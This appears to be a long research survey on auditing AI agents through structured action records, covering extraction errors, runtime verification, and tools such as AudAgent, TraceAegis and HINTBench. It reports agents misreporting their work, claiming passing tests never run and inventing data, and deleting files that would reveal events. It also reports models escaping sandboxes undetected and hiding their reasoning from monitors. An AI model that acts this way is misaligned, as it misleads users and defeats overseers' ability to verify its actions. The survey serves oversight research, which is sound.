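Their case record has slots for the actor, act and time, and also for the context, the evidence, an account of what happened and the agent's argument. The slot for the type of reason can hold "none", which means the institution has confirmed that the agent offers no reason, or "unknown", which means it can't tell yet. If the reason is unknown, a review step looks for the missing information, amends the record and records why. If the context has changed, the system reassesses which norms applied and whether the agent broke them.

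The distinction keeps the record accurate, but the system still classes a breach with an unknown reason as direct disobedience, exactly as it would if the agent had only wanted to save time. The system accepts an agent's justification only if it is relevant, fits the account of events and doesn't conflict with reliable evidence. These checks are sensible, given how often agents misreport their own work, but Slavkovik and colleagues leave open who or what would make them. They offer a conceptual design and no experiment.

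Keeping justified breaches on file helps an auditor spot flawed norms. If agents often break the same norm for good reasons, the norm probably needs rewriting, and the auditor would miss this if the system reported "no violation" each time. Keeping these breaches also means there are more cases to review.

Even with a correct record, someone still has to decide which reasons are good enough to break a norm. *PAVE* (Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) gives simulated pedestrians a test for deciding when to break a traffic rule. A model first puts the scene into structured form, including how far away any police officer is, what other people are doing, and the type, distance and severity of each hazard. It then scores the legitimacy of a violation from 1 to 100, based on whether obeying would cause real harm, whether the violation is as small as possible, and whether a lawful alternative would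 work. The model is instructed to obey the rule if the score falls below a threshold, but it assigns the score itself, so the decision still depends on the model's judgment.

With GPT-4o, the agents broke the relevant traffic rules at 81 percent of decision points while escaping from a fire, but broke unrelated rules only 2 percent of the time. They complied with officers' instructions 94 percent of the time. In another scenario, agents who were late for a meeting saw other people cross on red. Agents with PAVE and its threshold followed them 4 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for agents without PAVE and 39 percent for agents with PAVE but no threshold.

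The agents without PAVE broke the relevant rules at only 12 percent of decision points during the fire, and some of them queued at the red light. A checker with only the traffic rules would have rated them higher than the agents who escaped. A record of compliance can thus leave out why complying was a mistake.

PAVE guides an agent's choices rather than auditing them, but an auditor could reuse its slots for hazards, authority and alternatives. The threshold for justification would have to change, because Yehia and colleagues derive it from each agent's personality. A cautious agent therefore needs a stronger justification than a bold one, whereas an auditor would want the same standard for both. The severity and legitimacy scores are also judgements, so an extractor that supplied them would decide much of the verdict, as it would by recording an action as "theft". Each score would need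 a link to the alarm, message or sensor reading behind it, and the auditor would have to consider which alternatives the agent could have known about at the time.

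## What do extraction errors do to the verdict?

Extractors also get facts wrong, and the type of norm determines whether a mistake hides a violation or creates a false alarm. The refund agent's norm, "no refund over $100 before identity is verified", can go wrong both ways:

| What the extractor does | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|
| Misses the refund | hides a violation |
| Misses the identity check | false alarm |
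| Invents a refund | false alarm |
| Invents an identity check | hides a violation |
| Puts a late identity check before the refund | hides a violation |
| Attaches the check to the wrong customer | false alarm for one customer, and perhaps a hidden violation for the other |
| Turns "I did not issue a refund" into a refund | false alarm |
| Turns "I will verify the customer" into a check | hides a violation |
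| Records one customer under two names | false alarm, because the check seems to concern someone else |

In general, leaving a forbidden act out of the record hides a violation, and leaving out a required act creates a false alarm. Recording an act that didn't happen has the opposite effect in each case.

### How often extractors make mistakes

Many errors come from treating every verb as an event. *From Single- to Cross-Document* (Wen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts the mistakes language models make when they extract events from documents into six types. Three would matter most in an audit: recording as an event something that was only planned or predicted, something the text says did not happen, or something hypothetical. Negation needs care because "reject" and "deny" describe real events. If a bank rejects a transfer, the records should contain the rejection but no transfer.

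Wen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 propose events and correct its own list by comparing it with similar past mistakes. People checked 200 samples and found that 87 percent of the extracted events were right, but this figure doesn't count events the model missed.

The same confusion arises with agents' messages. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used Claude Haiku 4.5 to list the actions that coding agents said they planned to take. The model listed 171 actions from 50 passages, but the text did not present 33 of them as plans. Some came from a plan the agent was describing but not proposing. The model also missed a clearly stated intention in 9 passages.

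Some results are much better. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) examined all 6,014 triples that a research system had extracted from its sources and found problems in only 2.4 percent. Most of the flawed triples were related to the source but went beyond it. Only 0.65 percent of all triples had no basis in the source, and 0.27 percent distorted the direction or meaning of a relation, for example by reversing cause and effect. Again, the count leaves out facts that the system failed to extract.

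Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CMNIE*, measured both missed and invented entries on short Chinese news items about military affairs. The scores below are F1, out of 100. The last row compares people with one another before they had discussed their disagreements:

| Extractor | Events and their types | Participants and details | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, no special training | 39.4 | 31.8 | 24.2 |
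| Best score without special training | 49.4 | 34.4 | 24.2 |
| Best score with training on this task | 70.3 | 53.9 | 50.2 |
| Agreement between two people | 87.4 | 74.6 | 72.7 |

These scores are low partly because an answer had to match the reference wording exactly. When Yu and colleagues allowed up to two extra tokens, Llama 3.1 70B's score for participants and details rose from 29.5 to 43.7. An auditor would rarely care about such differences. People also often disagreed about who did what, so some extraction "errors" are disagreements about how to apply the schema.

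The action may be the hardest part of a record to extract correctly. *KGCQual* (2026) found that every system it tested was weaker on the relation in a triple, usually a verb, than on the things the relation connects. The prompt also matters. In *Evaluating LLMs for Zeolite Synthesis Event Extraction (ZSEE)* (2025), which used descriptions of chemical procedures, six models identified the type of event with F1 scores of 80 to 90, but GPT-5 mini's score for finding the words that signal an event ranged from 12 to 80 across prompts.

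These studies structured only the events or facts in a text and did not involve norms or verdicts. Newer models would probably do better, and tool-call logs are easier to structure because a script can copy the arguments. The TRAC experiments did use agent logs, and the accuracy of the models' labels depended heavily on the environment.

### How small errors add up

A verdict often depends on several records. Suppose an extractor captures each necessary record with probability 0.95 and its errors are independent. The chance that it captures all n records is 0.95ⁿ, which is 81 percent for four records and 60 percent for ten. To capture all ten in 95 percent of runs, it would need to capture each record 99.5 percent of the time.

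Invented violations accumulate in the same way. If 1 percent of steps yield one, the chance of at least one in a 33-step run is

1 − 0.99³³ ≈ 0.28

so the auditor would falsely flag 28 percent of compliant runs. For a run of 120 steps, about the average for the coding runs that Qi and colleagues collected, the figure is 70 percent.

If violations are rare, most flags will be wrong. For example, if 50 of 1,000 runs contain a violation that takes four records to prove, and each run has 33 steps, the auditor would have the records to prove about 41 of the violations but would also flag about 268 compliant runs.

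Real errors are unlikely to be independent. An extractor that misreads one tool's output will probably misread it every time, which concentrates the errors in fewer runs. With the same error rates, the chance of capturing all four records could range from 80 to 95 percent, and the share of compliant 33-step runs falsely flagged could range from 1 to 33 percent. So an auditor should measure error rates per run as well as per record.

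A missed record doesn't always change the verdict. If an agent with a daily limit of $250 makes three $90 purchases in a day, missing one hides the violation, but if it makes four, any three are enough to prove it. If each purchase has an independent 95 percent chance of being extracted, the auditor would catch 86 percent of the violations with three purchases and almost 99 percent of those with four.

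A rule checker offers no protection against these errors, since even the proof that TRAC's verdicts are sound assumes perfect labels.

### When a missing record counts as a missing event

Many rule checkers treat anything absent from the records as false, as the program for the repair-shop norm did. This closed-world assumption can produce wrong verdicts when the extractor has dropped events. A refund the extractor missed counts as proof of compliance, and an identity check it missed counts as proof of a violation. *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (2020) warns of both mistakes when a monitor treats an incomplete series of events as complete.

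Better reasoning can't solve this problem. *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) proves this for systems in which several machines send events to a central program and an adversary can block messages but can't forge them. The events and norms are structured, and a program gives the verdict.

Suppose a violation consists of two events on different machines, and the program has received a report of only one. The other event may never have happened, or the adversary may have blocked the message reporting it. The program has the same evidence in both cases, so if it must answer "violation" or "no violation" by a deadline, it will be wrong in one of them. It therefore needs a third answer, "unknown".

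An auditor who sees only extracted records is in the same position, but also has to check findings of violation, because a model extractor can invent events. In the system that Kekatos and colleagues study, every event that arrives is genuine, so a reported violation needs no extra check.

The program can at least detect missing evidence. Each machine numbers its events, so if events 41 and 43 arrive without 42, the program detects the gap. Losing the final event leaves no gap, so each machine also regularly reports its latest event number and the time. The program reports "no violation" only for a period in which it has every event from every relevant machine. In tests with simulated faults in a robot swarm, a simpler monitor gave three false all-clears, and this program gave none.

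An auditor could number the log entries and require the extractor to return either a record or "nothing to record" for each one. A program could then find any entry that the extractor had skipped, which numbering alone wouldn't reveal, but it couldn't tell whether "nothing to record" was correct.

The rule checker must also be able to represent missing knowledge. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) replaces each fact with two statements, "known to be true" and "known to be false". If neither holds, the fact is unknown. In one example, an ordinary temporal-logic monitor reached definite but wrong verdicts, while this version left those verdicts undecided. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (2019) describes two earlier auditing methods that check policies against logs with missing actions, and both use a third truth value.

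### Records made from the agent's own account

An extractor that works from an agent's final report will copy its omissions and false claims. In the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, agents typically took 59 actions and made four claims about them. When a model reconstructed the types of action from the report alone, its average F1 was only 0.20. Under the closed-world assumption, an auditor using such a report would treat most of the agent's actions as if they had never happened.

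Some of the claims were also false. One agent wrote "All tests pass" although it had only searched the test files and never run them. Another reported sending its changes to the shared code repository, but the log contained no such action. An extractor could copy both claims accurately and still produce records of events that never happened.

These errors may favour the agent. When agents departed from their plans, their reports tended to resemble the plan more closely than what they had done. If the plan included a required check that the agent skipped, the report could make the run look compliant.

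In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, 69 percent of the unfaithful claims overstated success. Another 13 percent misreported what the agent had observed. One agent, for example, reported that a to-do list had grown to 14 items when it had ten. Only 4 percent misstated whether or when an action happened, or what it changed. Records of actions may therefore be more reliable than records of their effects, at least when both come from an agent's report.

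Agents make such claims without pressure to deceive, and often when they have access to the correct information. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) defines an overclaim as a claim that conflicts with tool records already in the agent's context. It also cites a study of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 23 percent of misalignment episodes.

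The final state of the agent's workspace can be misleading too. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), some agents denied in their reports events that independent logs had recorded, and some had deleted or overwritten the file that would have revealed those events. The best sources are therefore logs that the tools and the environment write outside the agent's control.

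### Fixed vocabularies and strict formats

A fixed vocabulary reduces the number of names for the same thing. In *Towards Harnessing Large Language Models as Autonomous Agents for Semantic Triple Extraction*, Ananya, Tiwari and colleagues (2024) ran two extraction tools on news sentences labelled with five relations. The tools produced 90 different relation names between them, which the researchers had to match to the five by hand. A fixed vocabulary avoids that work, but an extractor can still encode one fact in two ways, as happened in the experiments on textual inference.

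To enforce a schema, developers can use constrained decoding, in which a program blocks any token that would break the required format as the model writes. Researchers have worried that this makes models reason less accurately. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, show why it need not. If y is the correct answer and Zₜ is the share of the model's probability that falls on permitted tokens at step t, then

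P(y with the constraint) = P(y without it) ÷ (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

Zₜ is never greater than 1, so the constraint can't make the correct answer less likely. Suppose a model gives the correct answer, "passed", a probability of 60 percent, "failed" 20 percent, and badly formed answers 20 percent. Blocking the badly formed answers raises "passed" to 75 percent.

The result holds only if the prompt and the model's prior reasoning stay the same and the schema permits the correct answer. If an identity check timed out but the slot allows only "passed" and "failed", the extractor is certain to be wrong. An audit schema therefore needs values such as "attempted", "planned" and "unknown".

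In tests of open-source models with up to 32 billion parameters, Nguyen and colleagues found that constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained output when the prompt and format were the same. Restricting answers to valid values helped most consistently, by up to 17.4 percent. An auditor could similarly limit the customer slot to customers in the log, which would prevent invented customers, though the extractor could still choose the wrong one.

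Asking for a format can lower a model's accuracy even when nothing enforces it. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested ten models on maths, science, logic and writing. On the reasoning tasks, the request alone lowered the average accuracy of the six open-weight models by 1 to 7 points. Three newer closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost no accuracy on average. Letting a model reason or answer freely before formatting the result recovered most of the loss.

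*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found the opposite pattern: enforcement did more harm than the request. Enforcement lowered Qwen3 8B's score by only 1.2 points but lowered the older Llama 3.1 8B's by 25.3. The effect seems to depend heavily on the model, so an auditor should compare accuracy with and without enforcement before choosing an extractor.

Small models need the most care. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that they can give a wrong answer in a valid format, which a format check will not catch. Writing a free draft first helps them too. In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026), where a 1-billion-parameter model had to answer in a strict format, drafting first raised its score on school maths problems from 15 to 39 percent. None of these experiments tested the extraction of action records, but an extractor could easily do the same by describing what happened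 in prose before filling in the slots.

### Several extractors and checks against the source

Another option is to have several models extract the same records and take a majority vote. If three extractors each capture a record 95 percent of the time and make independent errors, at least two will capture it 99.3 percent of the time. The chance of capturing all of ten records rises from 60 to 93 percent.

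Different models are likely to make mistakes on the same ambiguous passages. Wen and colleagues had three models label the relations between events, such as which came first or which caused the other. If the models disagreed, a stronger model decided. The final labels were still only 82 percent accurate in a sample of 100. Wen and colleagues don't report how accurate each model was alone, so it is unclear how much combining their labels helped.

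A majority vote can also hide a violation if only one of three extractors reports a forbidden payment, because the vote drops that record. An auditor could instead keep every disputed record, mark it as unknown and check the relevant passage in the log.

Checking each record against its source is a more direct test. *LLM-based Triplet Extraction from Financial Reports* (2026) uses a program to check whether each triple's relation is on the permitted list and whether its subject and object appear in the source text. This would catch an error such as 27.2 billion where the report had 27.1 billion. But the program can't detect a missing triple, and a triple that swaps sender and recipient would pass because both names are in the text.

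A model can check a claim's meaning as well as its wording, but it may accept too many claims. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model check agents' claims against the log, it accepted 67 percent of a sample of 99 claims, while a person accepted 36 percent. For claims about tool calls, a program that looks for the matching call is safer.

Corrections need checking too, because a change in one place can affect others. *Using LLMs to Develop Legal Rule Ontologies for Compliance Checking* (Sartor, Francesconi and Wyner, 2026) uses a model to translate British traffic rules into formal definitions of compliant and violating behaviour. It structures only the norms. The rules share terms, so a mistake in one can spread to others. A program checks each new rule and returns any errors to the model.

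Hsu and Lu (2026), in *Scoped Verification for Reliable Long-Horizon Agentic Context Evolution under Distribution Shift*, do something similar for an agent's instructions, which they store as a graph. After each change, their system checks the nearby instructions for conflicts and duplicates. After ten rounds of changes, the agent scored 0.66 on a strict measure of reliability, compared with 0.19 when the instructions were kept as plain text. The two systems had different budgets of model calls, so the graph structure may not explain the whole gain. An auditor who merges two customer names could likewise recheck only the records that mention either name.

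### Testing what models claim about preconditions

Preconditions and effects need their own tests because they often come from a model's general knowledge rather than the log. In *ProRAC*, Wu and Liu (2025) had models read a description of a situation, update it after each action and answer questions about the result. The models sometimes added preconditions that weren't in the instructions, dropped facts that should have stayed the same, or missed indirect effects. They also made mistakes about the starting situation, such as recording that a crate was on a pallet but not that the pallet was occupied.

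Updating the state one action at a time often improved accuracy. In one set of problems, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on questions about effects rose from 52 to 100 percent. But GPT-4o mini's accuracy in another set fell from 85 to 60 percent, perhaps because an early mistake carries over into every later state. Models produced both the extractions and the final answers, and the problems did not involve norms.

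Models also act as if preconditions hold when they don't. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) gave four models tasks with every action's requirements explained in English. A program checked the resulting plans against a hidden PDDL description. Depending on the prompting method, 46 to 64 percent of the plans contained an action whose preconditions were not met.

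Having the same model review each action before the agent took it made almost no difference. Impossible actions ended 66 percent of the attempts with a reviewer and 67 percent without one. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and their smaller versions, which are old and had no built-in reasoning, so current models may do much better. The result still favours using a program to check preconditions where a formal description exists.

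The description itself can be wrong, and past runs can help correct it. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026) asks models to repair flawed descriptions by adding or removing a precondition or effect. In one version, the models also receive runs known to succeed or fail. If a run fails at step 8, a correct description must allow the first seven steps and rule out the eighth. An auditor could use logged tool calls in the same way. If the description rules out refunds that succeeded in many runs, it probably contains an invented precondition. If this happens in only one run, the extractor more likely missed an earlier event.

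### Leaving the verdict open

When these checks find a gap or a conflict, the auditor can withhold a verdict until someone has looked at the log. Relying on a model to withhold a verdict unprompted would be risky. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues included impossible tasks, and the models recognised them as impossible in only 9 percent of attempts, even though the instructions explained how to declare a task unsolvable. A program should instead return "unknown" whenever a necessary record is missing, is disputed or lacks a valid source link.

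Abstaining when a record is missing prevents wrong verdicts but leaves more runs for people to review. If the program extracts each record correctly 95 percent of the time, 40 percent of the runs that depend on ten records would lack at least one. Someone would have to review all of those runs if the program detected every gap. Any gaps it missed would still lead to wrong verdicts.

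## How would an auditor of agents use such records?

An auditor who uses action records must turn a log into a finding that other people can check and dispute. This means capturing evidence while the agent works, extracting records from it, comparing them with the norms, and having a person review the result. Researchers have built systems for most of these steps, but each covers only part of the audit.

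### Capturing the evidence

No extractor can recover a fact that nobody logged. Park, McComb and colleagues (2026), in *A Traceable AI-Agent Operation Framework Using Graph-Based Procedures*, designed a log for an agent that operates a simulated nuclear plant. The agent chooses from 25 predefined actions, such as adjusting a valve or moving to the next step of a procedure. Before an action takes effect, a validation layer checks it against the simulator's rules and a graph of the procedure. Each log entry contains:

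- the time and the current step of the procedure
- the type, target and value of the action
- whether the layer accepted the action, and why
- the state of the plant before and after
- the agent's own explanation, as supporting information only

Such an entry is almost an action record, because it shows what the action depended on and what it changed. Entries also cover failed attempts. In one test, the agent tried to set a valve to 1.5 when the maximum was 1. The validation layer rejected the action and the plant's state stayed the same, so a log of state changes alone would omit the attempt. An auditor needs that entry if a norm forbids the attempt as well as the act. Here the behaviour and the procedure are both in structured form, and the validation layer accepts or rejects each proposed action. The prototype processed only six proposed actions, so it demonstrates a format but gives little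 evidence of reliability.

An auditor has more reason to treat the agent's explanation as secondary evidence as models become harder to monitor. Several properties that let people monitor agents are weakening, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which describes tests that the UK's AI Security Institute ran on unreleased models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind that account, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had expected.

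One of these properties is that models write down their reasoning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without writing out any working, including problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. An extractor that records the agent's plan from its written reasoning will therefore have less evidence to use.

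Logging only the actions would not solve the problem. AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The 45 percent figure excludes the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused, and AISI tested a version without the usual safeguards. Still, an auditor should keep the reasoning wherever the system records it.

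The EU's AI Act sets a legal minimum for the logs of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Under Articles 12, 19 and 26, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and their providers and the organisations that use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for systems like those that screen applicants, so an organisation should confirm which date now applies. Except for remote biometric identification, the Act doesn't list what the logs must contain, so a lawful log could omit an action's effects or the person who requested it.

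### Checking disclosures during the run

Some norms, such as those against disclosing personal data, are worth checking before the run ends, because nobody can undo a disclosure. *AudAgent* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2026) compares an agent's handling of personal data with a privacy policy while the agent works.

Four language models first read the policy. Each turns it into entries that state a type of data, how the agent may collect it, for what purpose, who may receive it and how long the agent may keep it. These slots resemble those of contextual integrity, with a time limit added. The system keeps the entries that at least three models produced. Suppose each of M models independently judges an entry correctly with probability α, and m of them vote for it. If the entry was as likely as not to belong in the policy beforehand, the probability that it does belong is now

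1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − α) ÷ α)²ᵐ⁻ᴹ)

With α = 0.8 and three votes out of four, this comes to 94 percent. The real figure is probably lower, because the models' errors aren't fully independent.

While the agent runs, a program called Presidio searches its messages and tool calls for personal data. AudAgent labels each item with how the agent got it, whether the task used it, which tool received it and how much time has passed. For each type of data, a small state machine advances as long as the labels satisfy the policy. If the state machine can't advance, AudAgent reports a violation. The data flows and the norms are both in structured form, and a program decides whether the agent broke a norm.

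In one demonstration of AudAgent, a user asks an agent to find more details about a friend called Bob and save them as a contact. The user has also forbidden the agent to give certain email addresses, including Bob's, to outside tools. When the agent puts Bob's address into a web search, AudAgent marks the call in red. In blocking mode, it stops the call.

The weakest part is recognising the data. Presidio found 75 percent of the personal data in one set of 100 prompts (F1 0.80) but only 52 percent in a harder set (F1 0.57), and anything it misses can hide a violation. Mistakes in the policy entries tend to cause false alarms instead. AudAgent reports any sensitive data that the entries don't cover, so if the vote drops a genuine permission, AudAgent will flag lawful use of that data. Of the 20 categories that Claude extracted from the Gemini privacy policy, 8 failed to get three votes, although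 some were only finer divisions of the same data.

Live checks suit norms that a single tool call can break. An auditor can't judge totals or unfinished duties until later, so it makes sense to divide the work. During the run, a script can copy the fields of each call and look up facts that may change, such as whether a contractor has security clearance. After the run, a model can extract records from the messages and check whether the agent did what it promised.

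### Choosing which runs to examine

An organisation with thousands of runs a day may want a quick way to decide which to examine first. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) learns what normal runs look like and flags departures from them. It reads the tool calls and results that pass through the gateway between an agent and its tools.

TraceAegis uses a program to work out from past normal runs which tools come first, which follow, and which can swap order. The program then splits each run into short units, and a language model summarises the conditions under which each unit occurs. This gives rules made of preconditions and actions. For an agent that directs patients to hospital departments, one rule links knee pain or arm pain to orthopaedics. TraceAegis flags a new run if its tool calls come in an unfamiliar order. It also flags a run whose calls come in a familiar order but under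 the wrong conditions, for instance if the agent sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department.

Liu and colleagues tested five models on this hospital agent and on an agent that submits purchasing requests. Each model looked for abnormal runs with and without TraceAegis:

| Model | Hospital, model alone (F1) | Hospital, with TraceAegis | Purchasing, model alone | Purchasing, with TraceAegis |
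|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.666 | 0.814 | 0.512 | 0.739 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.670 | 0.897 | 0.543 | 0.922 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.865 | 0.948 | 0.648 | 0.936 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.843 | 0.942 | 0.846 | 0.906 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.850 | 0.965 | 0.842 | 0.932 |

Every model improved, but the gain depended on how the system divided the runs. When Liu and colleagues removed the step that splits runs into units, the rules mixed several kinds of hospital visit together and left out some of the symptoms. DeepSeek-V3's score for the hospital agent fell to 0.756 and GPT-OSS's fell to 0.499. Each was lower than that model's score without TraceAegis, so badly organised records can be worse than having none.

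In a separate exercise at a technology company, TraceAegis flagged 132 of 140 abnormal sequences a team had planted. In one of them, a hidden instruction made an agent write its report before running the test the report was supposed to cover. Checking each call separately would probably have missed this.

However, TraceAegis compares structured behaviour with what agents usually do, rather than with norms. If a company's agents have always issued refunds without checking identity, it will learn that this is normal, even if it breaks a norm. A run can also be unusual without breaking a norm, so a flag is only a reason to look. An auditor could use such flags to decide which runs to extract in full.

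Some violations are visible only across many runs. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic looked for misuse when it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. One example is a click farm, which uses fake clicks to defraud advertisers. A single request to click a button could come from a click farm or from someone testing a website.

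A model first condenses each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a structured summary of a few hundred. The summary covers what the user wanted and what happened as a result. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the pattern, assigning a level of harm and citing representative interactions. A person reads the report and makes the final judgement. If the report suggests a violation, they check the cited interactions and a random sample of others before Anthropic acts. The summaries of behaviour are loosely structured, and the norms stay in ordinary language.

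Reviewers compared summaries with the original interactions and judged 96 percent accurate enough, and 98 percent complete enough, to decide whether there was harm. These are good results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. At that rate, though, a report based on 300 summaries would include about 12 that were too inaccurate for that purpose. Sumers and colleagues didn't compare verdicts from summaries with verdicts from the full interactions, so their results support using summaries to find cases but don't show how summaries affect the accuracy of verdicts.

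The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its list of harms didn't mention. An auditor may want a plain-language summary alongside the action records, because a summary can include things that nobody thought to create a field for.

### Labels that people apply consistently

A verdict that depends on an action's label is hard to defend if people would label the same action differently. Gao and colleagues measured this kind of agreement for Act-ONOMY, their taxonomy of agent actions, which has 10 broad actions, 46 sub-actions and 120 detailed categories. A model splits each turn of a trajectory into passages, labels each passage at all three levels, and attaches an exact quotation to every label as a link to the source.

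The table shows agreement as Cohen's or Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance:

| Level | Example | Two people | Three models | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | executing | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.66 to 0.79 |
| Sub-action | ending the run | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.56 to 0.64 |
| Detailed category | ending the run by submitting the work | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.27 to 0.33 |

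On the detailed categories, the models agree with one another far more than people do, and far more than they agree with people. The comparison is imperfect because the columns come from different samples and the models' figures include only passages that all three picked out. An auditor who measured reliability by running several models would get a high agreement score even for labels that people can't apply consistently.

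Detailed labels can still point to something worth examining. In one run, a coding agent noted that it should test its change, found that it couldn't run the server it needed, and submitted the work anyway. Gao and colleagues looked for this pattern in 32 other runs and found it in 4 of the 16 that failed and 1 of the 16 that succeeded.

Act-ONOMY categorises behaviour but gives no verdicts. Its categories describe how an agent works, whereas most norms concern what it did and to whom. "Execute code", for example, covers both running a test and deleting a database. An auditor would need more concrete action types, such as "refund" or "deletion", and should have two people label a sample before basing any verdict on the labels.

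### Finding the step

A reviewer who learns only that a run is risky still has to find out where it went wrong. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) measures how much harder it is for models to find the mistake than to recognize that a run is risky. The benchmark has 596 trajectories averaging 24 steps. In 430 of them, the agent makes one or more dangerous mistakes without anyone attacking or misleading it. In one run, an agent is looking up hotel addresses when one lookup fails, so it invents the missing address and reports that it found them all.

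The models read the raw log and gave all the verdicts. The norms were five general requirements in ordinary language: stay within what the user authorised, use only what the system supports, base claims on evidence, follow required procedures, and keep track of what has happened so far. An answer about the location counted as correct if it was within three steps of the labelled one. These are the F1 scores on the 536 synthetic runs:

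| Judge | Is the run risky? | Which step? | Which step and which of 5 requirements? | Which step and which of 12 subtypes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91.0 | 89.6 | 81.6 | 73.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.3 | 59.4 | 45.9 | 36.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.1 | 56.6 | 44.7 | 36.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.4 | 56.2 | 44.4 | 33.6 |

The first column averages the scores for risky and safe runs, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. Human scores are a better comparison. People were almost as good at finding the step as at flagging the run, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 21 points lower. The scoring was also generous, because it accepted any answer within three steps either way, which covers about 7 of the 24 steps in an average run. Giving the models more room to reason made little difference to how often they found the step, though newer models may do better.

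Action records are a natural remedy because each record has a position in the log, so a rule checker that finds a claimed address with no successful lookup behind it has also found the step. A model judge that reads the whole log must detect the same mismatch and then identify its position. Wang and colleagues didn't test this remedy, and the ledger experiments by Nagarajan and colleagues scored verdicts on whole runs. The closest evidence comes from TRAC, which beat model judges when scoring required the right step, but the norms suited its program. A simple, direct test would be to give the models numbered action records of the HINTBench runs and score their answers in the same way.

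The benchmark also shows that judging early leads to errors. When Wang and colleagues cut off each risky run just after the first dangerous action, the best model scored only 64.4 on whether the run was risky. Most models too often called these partial runs safe. This is another reason to reserve live checks for norms that a program can apply to a single call.

### From a finding to a review

Suppose that a rule checker has found the violation in the earlier example, where an agent refunded $180 and verified the customer afterwards. The finding could look like this:

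| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Norm | no refund over $100 before identity is verified (version 3) |
| Verdict | violated, according to the rule checker |
| Deciding record | refund_1: $180 on order 71 at 10:02:40 |
| Missing record | successful identity check on customer 9 before 10:02:40 |
| Source links | log entries 1 and 2 |
| Range of the search | this conversation, from its start to 10:02:40 |
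| Status | awaiting review |

Nobody can link to an event that didn't happen, so the finding has to show which part of the log the program searched. The reviewer then knows to ask whether the customer passed a check in an earlier conversation.

The reviewer should start from the log entries, because the extractor may have recorded them incorrectly. If it did, the reviewer corrects the record, and the program reruns every verdict that relied on it. If the record is right but the formal rule misstates the norm, someone has to correct the rule, and every finding based on it is in doubt. If the agent had a good reason, the breach can stay on file with the reason attached, as Slavkovik and colleagues recommend. The organisation should keep the original finding and the reviewer's explanation, so that a second reviewer can reverse the decision.

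An auditor who reviews only the flagged runs will not find the violations that the system missed. Sumers and colleagues' reviewers look at a random sample of interactions as well as the cited ones, and an auditor could also sample the unflagged runs. If people read the full logs of 300 randomly chosen unflagged runs and find no violations, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 in 100 unflagged runs contains one, provided that the readers would have recognised a violation.

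### When the check or the norm changes

Compliance software often produces a list of violations and then discards it, so the next check reports the same violations as if they were new. *The Violation Situation Pattern* (Kamali Lassem, Song and Ali, 2026) instead stores each violation as a lasting node in a graph. The node contains the rule, the period of the violation, links to the evidence, and one of five states: detected, under review, confirmed, remediated or dismissed. Every change of state adds an entry recording who made it, when and why, and the software never overwrites these entries.

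The program identifies each node by the rule's name and the things involved, such as a contract and the person who signed it. When the check runs again, the program finds the existing node and extends its period. If a reviewer had dismissed the violation, its status goes back to "detected" and the dismissal stays in its history.

Because this identity doesn't depend on how the program detects a violation, a company can improve the check without losing past reviews. Kamali Lassem and colleagues demonstrate this with the GDPR's requirement to report a data breach to the authorities within 72 hours. They used 73 decisions by European regulators, 65 of which had found a violation:

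| Version of the check | Violations found | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks only for a missing notification | 12 of 65 | 0 of 8 | 0.312 |
| Also looks for a late notification | 28 of 65 | 0 of 8 | 0.602 |

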